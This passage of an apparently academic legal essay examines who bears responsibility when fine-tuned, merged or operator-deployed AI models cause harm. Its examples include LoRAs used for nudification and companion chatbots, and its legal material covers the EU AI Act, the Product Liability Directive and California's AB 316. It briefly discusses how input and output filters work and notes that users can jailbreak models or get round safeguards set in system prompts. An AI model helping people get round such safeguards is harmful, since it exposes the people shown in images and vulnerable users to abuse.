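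The principle seems to suit AI models well. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who build a base model may not know how or why others will fine-tune it. The fine-tuner chooses the new training examples and can compare the model's behavior before and after training. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose using that comparison to assign fault. If a retained copy of the base model behaves acceptably in standard tests and the modified version does not, it is reasonable to blame the modification. They would generally not hold the base developer responsible unless, for instance, it failed to warn people about limitations it knew of.

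But Wang and colleagues also note that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it. Someone who trains a LoRA on pictures of skin may not know what else it will change. Holding all fine-tuners responsible for every effect would be harsh, so the law has to decide which changes are big enough to make them responsible. The EU answers this quite differently in the AI Act and in its product liability rules.

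### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, and so takes on a provider's duties, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to them unless the EU's Court of Justice disagrees. They do not apply to liability law.

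A developer can count as a model's provider even if it gives the model away or has someone else build it. A developer that uploads a model to a repository hosted by another company is the provider. The first upload to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market. However, the Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a student who shares a model for fun may fall outside it.

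A person who modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk.

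If a base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁴. A LoRA that took 10¹⁹ operations uses 0.001 percent of that, so its maker would have to train 100,000 of them to use as much computing power as the threshold. And 10¹⁹ is a high estimate for a LoRA. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than a day to perform that many, whereas a LoRA of a particular person can take 15 minutes, or about 10¹⁷ operations on the same card.

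| What the modifier knows about the base model | Threshold in operations | Share of the threshold that a 10¹⁹ LoRA uses |
|---|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ | 0.001% |
| Computing power unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.03% |
| Computing power unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.0003% |

Oddly, the threshold is 30 times lower for a modifier who cannot find out how much computation went into this base model than for one who can. Training a LoRA takes far less computation than either threshold. The people who published almost 35,000 model variants for depicting identifiable individuals are therefore very unlikely to count as providers, although each variant gave a model an ability that can do serious harm.

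Because the one-third rule is only indicative, the European Commission could in principle still find that a modification that used little compute made a significant difference. It seems reluctant to do so. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", namely when they exceed the one-third threshold.

### Why the Commission set the bar so high

Many European businesses modify existing models rather than develop their own. A European Commission spokesperson said that those who make small changes "should not be unduly burdened", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission also wanted a measure that developers could estimate easily, though it concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on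 the same data takes more computation.

The Commission also argues that a modification above the threshold has probably used a lot of new data, so it is worth requiring a copyright policy and a public summary of that data. It adds that the provider of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. The Commission accepts that few modifications now exceed the threshold, but expects the number to grow as people use more computing power to modify models.

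These are good reasons for limiting paperwork, and most of the duties in question are paperwork. If the stranger had become a provider, Article 53 would have required a copyright policy, a summary of the training pictures and, unless the LoRA had an open licence, documents about it. None of this would have stopped the stranger from publishing a LoRA that undresses people. A lower threshold would have burdened thousands of harmless fine-tuners and done little for the colleague in the photograph. The Article 55 duties to assess and reduce risks would matter more, but they apply only to those who modify the very largest models.

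The rule appears unchanged. The Commission's FAQ still included it in April 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of compute thresholds, but did not specify which ones. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the 10²³ threshold it describes is the one from 2025. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

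A newer part of the Act has no compute threshold. As Mayer Brown explain, since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to place an AI system on the EU market if it is meant to make CSAM or non-consensual intimate pictures of identifiable people, or if it lacks reasonable measures to prevent this. The ban also covers deployers who use a system to make such material. The photo editor is clearly an AI system, but a LoRA file probably is not, since it does nothing by itself. The ban therefore seems to apply more readily to the site's developer than to the stranger.

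### Judging a modification by what it does

An alternative is to measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to do this. A regulator could test the original and modified models directly, comparing either their overall abilities or their answers to individual questions. Or it could use proxies that are easier to measure, such as the method of fine-tuning and the amount of data and computation, once experiments had established how well these predict changes in behaviour. The researchers did not propose a threshold, and they think there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one.

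Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with a structured review of whether the modification introduces or increases a risk. Under their test, a LoRA fine-tune that used little compute could count as a substantial modification if it was dangerous enough.

The AI Act does something similar for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties, however little computation the change took. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general chatbot and uses a prompt template to turn it into a recruiting tool. The company becomes a provider without training anything. These rules will not apply until December 2027, and pornography is not on the list of high-risk uses.

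Tests of behaviour or risk come closer to what people care about, but they take much more work to apply. Someone who spent 15 minutes making a LoRA will not spend a week evaluating it, and no regulator could check the 2 million models on Hugging Face. Judging a fine-tune by its purpose may be more practical, at least when its name, description or training pictures make the purpose obvious.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

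The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) concerns compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so the new rules will probably not help people harmed by models released years ago.

Under the directive, software, including AI systems, is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. If a product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, the manufacturer is liable for the damage the defect causes, even without proof of carelessness. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

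If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker is liable along with the product's manufacturer, provided the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. Components can be intangible, so a LoRA or a set of base weights could qualify. An injured person can claim the full amount from any liable party, and the liable parties then have to divide it among themselves.

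Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules define "substantial", the directive uses their definition. Otherwise, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. The test does not depend on computing power, and a LoRA that turns a photo editor into a tool for undressing people could easily meet it.

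Courts have little reason to use the one-third rule to decide liability, even if it is a product safety rule, because the Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability. Hacker and Holweg want every new provider under the AI Act to also be a new manufacturer under the directive, but they would use their own risk-based test for both.

Under the directive, a modifier also avoids liability if it proves that the damage came from a part of the product that the modification did not affect. The original manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. That defence fails if the defect came from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which includes modifications it authorised. It is unclear whether an open licence, which allows everyone to modify a model, authorises any particular LoRA. The base developer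 would have a stronger defence if its licence forbade the LoRA's use.

The directive's biggest limit here is that it does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the stranger shared the LoRA freely as a hobby, the colleague cannot claim against the stranger under these rules. But a business that builds the LoRA into its own product is liable for the LoRA's defects, so the photo editor's developer, assuming it is a business, would be liable for a file that a stranger made. This seems fair, since the developer chose to use the file and could have tested it first. Black Forest Labs probably could not rely on the exemption, because it is a company and its non-commercial licence is not open-source in the usual sense.

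Online platforms are liable mainly as a last resort. The rule covers platforms where consumers make contracts with traders. Such a platform can be liable if it presents a product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the platform, or someone under its authority, was supplying it, and then fails to identify a responsible business within a month of being asked. A free download from a pseudonymous hobbyist does not fit this description well.

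The colleague must also have suffered damage that the directive covers, which means death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. If she developed depression, she might have a claim. If she was humiliated but not ill, she would have to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

A base developer can try to control fine-tuners through a licence. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), one of which covered the first versions of Stable Diffusion. That licence let people use, modify and share the model but banned a list of harmful uses. Anyone who distributed a modified version had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Google's Gemma licence, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), similarly required distributors to give recipients a copy of the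 agreement, and restricted the generation of sexually explicit content.

If everyone in the chain did this, the restriction would stay with the model. The photo editor's developer would find the restriction attached to the stranger's LoRA and could not plausibly claim ignorance.

RAIL licences spread quickly, from 1 percent of the licensed model repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022 to 24 percent, or 41,700 repositories, in January 2024, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). However, *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found that 65 percent of all model repositories there had no licence, which suggests that RAIL licences covered roughly 8 percent of the total.

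According to the European Commission, a licence can forbid seriously dangerous uses and still qualify as open source under the AI Act, provided the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly.

A licence is still a weak way to make fine-tuners answer for harm. It is an agreement between the developer and the model's users, so the colleague in the photograph generally cannot enforce it. The developer can, but first has to discover the breach and find the person responsible. Even then, the developer may have no right to enforce the licence. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in 2024 that copyright may not protect model weights at all, in which case the terms may not bind someone who obtains a copy without agreeing to them.

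Platforms can use a licence more immediately. Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to China's leader Xi Jinping, including a singing-voice imitation, and cited the licence of the underlying project. The licence gave the company a reason to act without deciding whether the models were illegal. The case also shows that platforms can use licence terms against satire as well as abuse.

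### How licence terms get lost

People often drop a model's licence restrictions when they pass it on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and of 140,000 software projects on GitHub. They traced which projects used which models and compared their licences. In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developer had removed restrictive clauses by releasing the work under a permissive licence.

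Licence restrictions also get dropped between one model and the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared the licences of models with those of their descendants, among about 2 million models on Hugging Face, and found that changes ran mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The licences could be arranged in an order so that 84 percent of all changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Seven of the first eight licences in that order were commercial or otherwise restrictive, including versions of the Llama, Gemma and RAIL licences.

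Neither study shows that these people meant to evade the rules. A developer may pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the original one, or may think the chosen licence covers only the new code. A missing clause also does not mean that anyone misused the model.

Relabelling a model hides the original terms from the next person, even though they still apply. The stranger might have started from a model whose terms prohibit pornography and published the LoRA under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The photo editor's developer would then see only "MIT" on the download page. In that case it is reasonable to put more of the blame on the stranger, who had the original terms and failed to pass them on.

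Some of these licence problems are easy to fix. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4 percent of the licence conflicts in software applications. A repository could run a similar check whenever someone uploads a fine-tune and names its base model. This would catch careless mistakes, but not uploaders who lie about the base model or leave it out.

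### Hobbyists, pseudonyms and merged models

Holding fine-tuners responsible for their changes makes most sense when a company adapts a model and sells the result. Such a company can test its version, buy insurance and pay compensation. Many fine-tuners are hobbyists who earn nothing, and both the AI Act and the directive treat them leniently for that reason. Requiring safety tests would drive away people who make LoRAs for watercolour painting or rare languages, with little benefit to anyone.

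Being a hobbyist is a much weaker excuse for someone who deliberately makes a tool for abuse. A person who trains a LoRA on nudes, names it accordingly and gives it away may do as much harm as one who sells it for five dollars. The commercial test makes sense for deciding who should keep documents or be liable without fault, but it is a poor test for intentional wrongdoing. Criminal law and ordinary claims for intentional or negligent injury can apply whether or not anyone paid for the model.

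A more practical problem is that people can fine-tune models under pseudonyms. Even if the law clearly holds the fine-tuner responsible, that does little to help a victim who cannot find them.

Merged models are harder still, because it isn't obvious who made the relevant change. To merge two models of the same design, a person combines each number in one with the matching number in the other:

*W* = *a* · *W*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *W*₂

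With *a* at 0.5, the result is a simple average. Merging involves no training and takes little computing power. People also merge models that are themselves merges, so a popular merge can have dozens of ancestors by different authors.

It is unclear how the one-third rule applies to merged models. When estimating the cumulative compute behind a merged model, the European Commission includes the compute used to train the weights that were combined. Suppose a hobbyist merges four fine-tunes of a base model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Adding up the full training of all four gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, enough to trigger the Act's presumption of systemic risk. Counting their shared base only once gives little more than 3 × 10²⁴, well below that level. The second method seems more sensible, but the guidelines do not specify it. They also do not specify whether the ancestors' training counts towards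 the one-third threshold for a modification, or only the small amount of computation used for the merge.

The directive's defence for modifiers is little help to someone who merges models, because averaging changes nearly every weight and leaves no obviously unaffected part. The ancestor models' licences may also conflict. If one prohibits commercial use and another prohibits sexual content, the merged model should carry both restrictions, but its maker may see neither if an earlier uploader dropped them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that the AI Act tacitly assumes clearly separated roles. That assumption fits merged models as badly as it fits the AI agents they discuss.

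It may be impossible to trace what each source model contributed to a merged model, but someone chose to combine them. If a company merges models and sells the result, it seems fair to hold it responsible for the whole model, including inherited faults, because it could have tested the result or used models with a clearer history. A hobbyist who merged the same models for fun has a better excuse, unless the abusive purpose was obvious from the models used.

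## The case for holding those who write the system prompt and run the application responsible

A company that merges models and sells the result could have tested it, even though others trained the parts. The same reasoning applies to a company that trains nothing and builds a product on a model it downloaded. Such a company, known in the industry as the operator, writes the system prompt, runs the application and deals with the public.

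Those who would hold operators responsible argue first that the operator gives the model its purpose. Black Forest Labs released a general tool for editing pictures, and the stranger uploaded a file that does nothing by itself. The photo editor's developer turned the two into a service, chose whom to offer it to and decided whether to check what visitors did with it. The developer could also watch the site in use and switch it off within minutes, probably before Black Forest Labs had heard of it. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) takes a similar view of face-swap apps and urges litigators to pursue app makers that are clearly negligent about safeguards.

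### What an operator can and cannot set

The operator of the companion app built on gpt-oss-20b makes many decisions, including whether and how to check people's ages when they sign up. Asking people to type in a birth date stops almost nobody. Requiring an identity document or a face scan stops more people but means collecting sensitive data.

When the user types a message, an input filter can check it before it reaches the model. The filter is usually a smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Operators don't have to build their own, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Meta's Llama Guard are open-weight models made for this job. The app then combines the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message into one text, which the model uses to generate a reply. An output filter can check the reply and, if necessary, replace it with a helpline number. The operator can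 also keep a log, look for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters, and ban them.

The photo editor needs the same safeguards, but an output filter matters more there because visitors can phrase an instruction in many ways, and a LoRA may respond to words that look innocent. A filter that checks the finished picture for nudity works regardless of how the visitor phrased the instruction or which file made the image possible.

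Filters make mistakes, and the operator chooses which kind they make more often, because a stricter setting stops more abusive edits but also more innocent ones. Suppose visitors make 100,000 edits a day, of which 100 are attempts to undress someone in a photo. A filter that catches 95 percent of those attempts and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else will stop 95 abusive edits and about 1,000 innocent ones, many of them probably edits of beach photos.

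An operator can change what the weights contain only by training them, which makes it a fine-tuner as well. It can use the system prompt to instruct a model not to discuss something, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a persistent user may still get the model to discuss it.

Open weights make the operator's choices matter more, because an operator running a downloaded model has no filters or account bans except those it sets up itself. An operator building on a closed model usually has the laboratory's as well.

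### The system prompt as a design choice

A system prompt is text, but it works much like part of a product's design. The operator chooses it, could have chosen another, and gives it to every user. xAI attributed two notorious episodes of Grok's behaviour in 2025 to changes in the model's instructions rather than its weights.

Suppose the companion app's prompt tells the model to always stay in character and to discourage users from leaving. A user writes that he wants to die, and the character answers with its usual flirting. His family would argue that a careful operator would have added an exception for suicidal users.

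American courts often judge such arguments by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would avoid. Judge Learned Hand put the comparison as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. If a filter for suicidal messages costs the app $200,000 a year and would prevent one death every ten years, and a court values that loss at $5 million, *P* × *L* is $500,000 a year and leaving out the filter is careless. An extra sentence in the prompt costs almost nothing, so the operator would have trouble defending its absence even if it would rarely help. Courts seldom do this sum literally, and nobody knows *P* very well before the first injury.

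Many states ask a claimant alleging a design defect to show a reasonable alternative design, which is unusually easy to do for a system prompt. An expert can write an alternative prompt and test it on the same weights. By contrast, to show that Stability could have released a safer image model, a claimant has to argue about a different model, trained on different data, that many users disliked. With a system prompt, the claimant still has to show that the alternative would have made a difference. Because a model may answer the same message differently each time, the expert would have to run both prompts many times. If the original produced a dangerous reply in 40 of 1,000 runs and the alternative in 4 of 1,000, that would be good evidence that the wording mattered.

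The operator may argue that a fictional character is expression, not a product. In *Garcia*, the court let product claims against Character Technologies proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Missing age checks and filters are matters of design. A character's personality is harder to classify, because the few sentences that define it both express an idea and control how the product behaves. An instruction to keep people talking seems closer to design, since users never read it and it serves the operator's business rather than the story.

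Many companion apps let users write the characters, so the operator and the user each write part of the prompt. It would be reasonable to hold the operator responsible for its filters and the text it puts in every prompt, but for a user's character mainly when the operator promoted it or had been warned about it.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that a defect arose after release if the defect came from software or a missing safety update within its control. An operator that runs its app online still controls the prompt after release, so it could rarely use this defence for a bad prompt.

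### How laboratories divide duties with operators

Laboratories that sell access to models make operators accept much of this responsibility by contract. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how its models should behave, distinguishes Anthropic, operators and users. By accepting Anthropic's usage policy, operators take on responsibility for appropriate use within their products. Claude is supposed to treat an operator somewhat as an employee treats a manager. It should follow an odd instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but give the operator less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do.

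Operators may restrict Claude, but may not use it against its users. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell users when it cannot help, direct them to emergency services if a life is at risk, and not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. No operator can authorize Claude to generate CSAM. The usage policy also requires operators to disclose that a public chatbot is an AI and, in fields such as law and medicine, to have a qualified professional review certain outputs before anyone relies on them.

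The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranked the operator's instructions above the user's and below OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI's usage policies separately forbid non-consensual intimate content.

Most of this arrangement disappears with open weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a usage policy that requires users to do little more than comply with applicable law. The companion app's operator therefore promised OpenAI almost nothing about minors, disclosure or filters.

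Meta asks for more in its Llama 4 licence, which incorporates an acceptable use policy that forbids, among other things, exploiting children and failing to tell users about known dangers of the operator's system. The licence also requires the operator to indemnify Meta, meaning the operator covers the cost if somebody else sues Meta over what the operator did with the model. But an injured person can still sue Meta, and the indemnity is worth nothing if the operator has no money.

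These documents are weak evidence of who ought to be responsible, because the laboratories wrote them and benefit from them. They may still matter in court, because an operator that accepted a rule about disclosing dangers cannot easily claim that it never thought about them.

### California's AB 316

In 2024, Air Canada defended itself before a Canadian tribunal after the chatbot on its website gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

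California has ruled out a version of that defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's sponsor had in mind cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

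The three verbs cover most of the photo editor's supply chain. Black Forest Labs developed the model, the stranger modified it, and both the site's developer and the visitor used it. An earlier draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, covered only those who "developed or used" AI, so the stranger could have argued that it didn't apply to them. A platform that only stores files doesn't obviously do any of the three, though one that runs the model on its own machines might count as using it.

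Two industry groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed the bill as premature and likely to stifle innovation and increase liability, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In a letter to the governor, the University of San Diego (2025) argued that the bill only clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be.

The letter is more accurate, because AB 316 removes one defence and creates no new claim. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The photo editor's developer can't argue that the model acted on its own, but can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the LoRA did, or that the stranger was more to blame. In many cases a lawyer could use the same facts to support one of these permitted arguments. The statute's main effect is probably to keep the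 argument on what people and companies did.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

The EU has gone further by making some applications illegal to offer. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, one on realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other on CSAM. The regulation is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that mostly postponed other AI Act duties. Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

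Providers break the law in either of two situations. The simpler is offering a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. The other has several conditions, all of which a regulator must establish:

- the system's design, training or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result;
- producing it does not require significant technical modification;
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and that correct misuse once somebody observes or reports it.

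The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, filtering outputs, detecting abuse, acting on complaints and "safe prompt design". EU law therefore now recognises a system prompt as a possible safety measure. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This is slightly softer than the article itself, which requires safeguards to prevent the material "reliably". An operator would be unwise to rely on the softer wording, because preambles help courts interpret EU law but do not override its articles.

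The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, or edits to an existing intimate picture that do not make it more revealing. Virtual fitting rooms are allowed if they expose no intimate parts or the person shown has explicitly agreed. Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so they commit no offence if it produces a nude by accident.

The photo editor would fail the second test. A visitor who types an instruction modifies nothing, and the LoRA makes the result reproducible. The developer might not have known what the LoRA could do, but the standard is what was reasonably foreseeable, and a few trial edits would have shown its capabilities. A filter on finished pictures might have kept the site legal.

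The provider is harder to identify when a hobbyist builds a free nudification tool and runs it on a platform's computers, for example as a Hugging Face Space. The hobbyist developed the tool and offers it under a username, which fits the Act's definition of a provider even though nobody pays. But a free hobby project may not be commercial enough to count as placing a system on the market. The ban also covers "putting into service", which means supplying a system for first use to a deployer, or for one's own use. Private visitors are not deployers, and "own use" does not describe a public demonstration well. An open-source licence would not help the hobbyist, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

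The platform probably isn't the provider either, since it didn't develop the tool or put its name on it. If it makes the tool available commercially, for instance by selling visitors computing time, it looks more like what the Act calls a distributor. The ban lists placing on the market, putting into service and use, but not distribution. On this reading, a free tool could do a lot of harm without anyone breaking the ban, unless a regulator interprets commercial activity broadly.

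| Party | Likely role under the AI Act | Position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs, releasing weights only | Provider of a model | Probably outside, since the ban covers systems |
| Black Forest Labs, running a hosted service | Provider of a system | Needs reasonable and adequate safeguards |
| The photo editor's developer | Provider of a system | Needs safeguards that also deal with the LoRA |
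| A hobbyist with a free tool on a platform | Provider, if the activity counts as commercial | Uncertain |
| The platform whose computers run the tool | Perhaps a distributor | Probably outside |
| A business that uses the editor to make nudes of real people without consent | Deployer | Forbidden |
| A private visitor who does the same | None | Outside, though criminal law may apply |

The Commission may settle some of these questions in its guidelines for the ban. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The guidelines also need to explain what counts as a "significant technical modification". Loading a LoRA takes a couple of minutes and no special skill, but it changes what the model can do. If loading one doesn't count as significant, someone who offers a downloadable editing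 program would have to guard against other people's LoRAs as well.

In April, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) was worried that a ban could go too far. It argued that providers and deployers who take proper precautions should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems, and that open-source developers might need extra protection. The final text partly addresses these concerns. When people get around a safeguard, the corrective measures expected depend on how the provider released the system, including whether the release was open-source. But there is no general exemption for jailbreaks, and providers must account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards.

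EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and added it through the wrong process, when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. EDRi also points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover (Euronews, 2026). For small companies, the Act caps the fine at the lower figure. If the photo editor had an annual turnover of €1 million, it could be fined at most €70,000.

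Who enforces the rules depends partly on who built the model. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise most others, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A national authority would therefore supervise the photo editor. The week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's parliament had not yet scheduled a vote on its law.

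### An audit of face-swap apps

Daffalla and colleagues checked how many operators of face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another person's body, already have such safeguards. They found 420 apps by searching for "face swap" in Apple's and Google's app stores. They excluded 265, mostly because the apps did not work or could not combine two still pictures of the user's choosing, and tested the other 155 by hand.

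The researchers acted like an ordinary user with no technical skill. They uploaded a picture of a clothed person and a picture of a nude body to each app, and asked it to put the face from the first onto the second. They tested each app with four pairs of pictures, covering men and women with light and dark skin. They used only AI-generated pictures, to avoid abusing a real person.

| Result | iPhone apps (85) | Android apps (70) | All apps (155) |
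|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four nude swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Blocked some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

This test was easy to pass, because the user gave the app a nude picture, which any basic nudity filter should have detected. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit pictures and then made one anyway.

The filters that worked only some of the time failed more often on people with dark skin. Of the 16 apps that blocked some swaps, eight failed only on a dark-skinned person and three only on a light-skinned one. Reface, which has more than 100 million installs on Android, blocked every picture except that of the dark-skinned man. The numbers are small, but an operator whose filter protects only some people could hardly claim to prevent abuse "reliably".

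Neither an app's popularity nor what its operator wrote about it predicted whether it was safe. None of the store descriptions mentioned making nudes. The researchers found terms of service for 106 of the 155 apps, and 38 required users to get consent from the people in their pictures, but apps with such terms were no more likely to block a nude swap. Regulators and courts should therefore give little weight to an operator's terms of service as evidence of care.

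Android apps did better than iPhone apps. Daffalla and colleagues suggest this may be because Google requires apps that generate content with AI to block prohibited material, while Apple has no specific rule of that kind. The difference is statistically significant, but the two stores attract different developers, so the rule may not be the cause.

The researchers used one search term and left out apps that swap faces only in video. Because they tested apps and not models, it is unknown how many of the apps ran on open weights. The audit came out in May 2026, before the EU ban applied, and operators may have improved their apps since. Still, if the 109 apps work the same way today and are on sale in the EU, most of them are probably illegal there.

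American law provides fewer remedies. Daffalla and colleagues explain that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal duty applies to services where people share pictures, while these apps create pictures without hosting them for others. Minnesota passed the first state ban on nudification apps in April 2026, but it may not survive a First Amendment challenge. Many operators are also abroad. Only three of the 70 Android apps came from developers in the United States, and the largest groups were in India and China.

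### Whether small operators can test what they did not train

Small operators can fairly object that they did not train the model and cannot know everything it might do. The photo editor's developer may be one person, and the AI Act's open-source exemption may leave that person without the model's documentation. Gardhouse and colleagues describe similar information gaps between model makers, system builders and deployers, and argue that AI agents widen these gaps.

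The objection is strong for rare failures. If an operator runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure, it can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because at that rate there is still about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. A companion app that passes 1,000 test conversations could still fail in up to 0.3 percent of real ones, which is 150 failures a day if it handles 50,000 conversations. Few small companies can test enough to rule this out, so it would be unreasonable to blame them for every strange reply. It is more reasonable to expect them to watch for failures after launch and fix the ones they find.

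But the objection is weak for failures that anyone can find in an afternoon. Daffalla and colleagues exposed failures in 109 apps by testing each with four pairs of pictures, without knowing anything about the models inside. The photo editor's developer could have tried a dozen obvious instructions with the LoRA switched on. If the results were bad and the developer could not fix them, it could have left the LoRA out and lost only some realism in how skin looked.

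Money is not always the obstacle, either. Of the 109 apps that allowed every nude swap, 61 charged for face swapping, at an average of about $5.50. Those prices don't show how much profit the apps made, but a business with the skills to build a payment page can usually install a nudity filter.

Responsibility for a hidden danger should move towards whoever knew about it. The Digital Omnibus does this for high-risk systems. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It has no matching duty towards the operator of a companion app or a photo editor, who needs the information just as much.

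Strict duties would also put open models at a disadvantage. A small operator that fears liability may switch to a closed model whose developer supplies the filters and monitoring. That might make its product safer, but it would give a few large laboratories more control over what others can build. Free, well-tested filters that work with any open model would reduce the pressure to switch and give operators less excuse for running a model without filters.

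## The case for shielding platforms that host other people's models

Small operators usually download open weights, and the filters that go with them, from a hosting platform. The main argument for a legal shield is that a platform liable for whatever people did with those files would have good reason to stop offering many of them. Supporters add that a platform such as Hugging Face did not make a stranger's LoRA or choose to build it into a photo editor.

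### Why a host cannot vet every file

Spending ten minutes reviewing each of the 2 million models on Hugging Face would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 170 people, and users would keep uploading more in the meantime. Ten minutes wouldn't be enough anyway, because a file of weights contains only numbers, and a reviewer has to run the model and guess which instructions to try. Cheng (2025), in *Code as Content*, contrasts this with ordinary software, where reading the code gives a good sense of how the program will behave.

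LoRAs make it harder for platforms to check models for harmful abilities, because some of these abilities appear only when LoRAs are combined. A thousand LoRAs for the same base model can form 499,500 different pairs.

The host also cannot tell from a file how people will use it. An art student, a medical illustrator and a harasser may all want the same model for drawing realistic nudes. Publishing such a general-purpose model is legal in most places. Laws against abusive tools usually apply only to tools made, adapted or offered for abuse.

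### Why liability would lead to over-removal

A host that could be liable for any file would compare what it gains by keeping the file with what it might lose. It would keep a doubtful file only if

*v* > *p* × *L*

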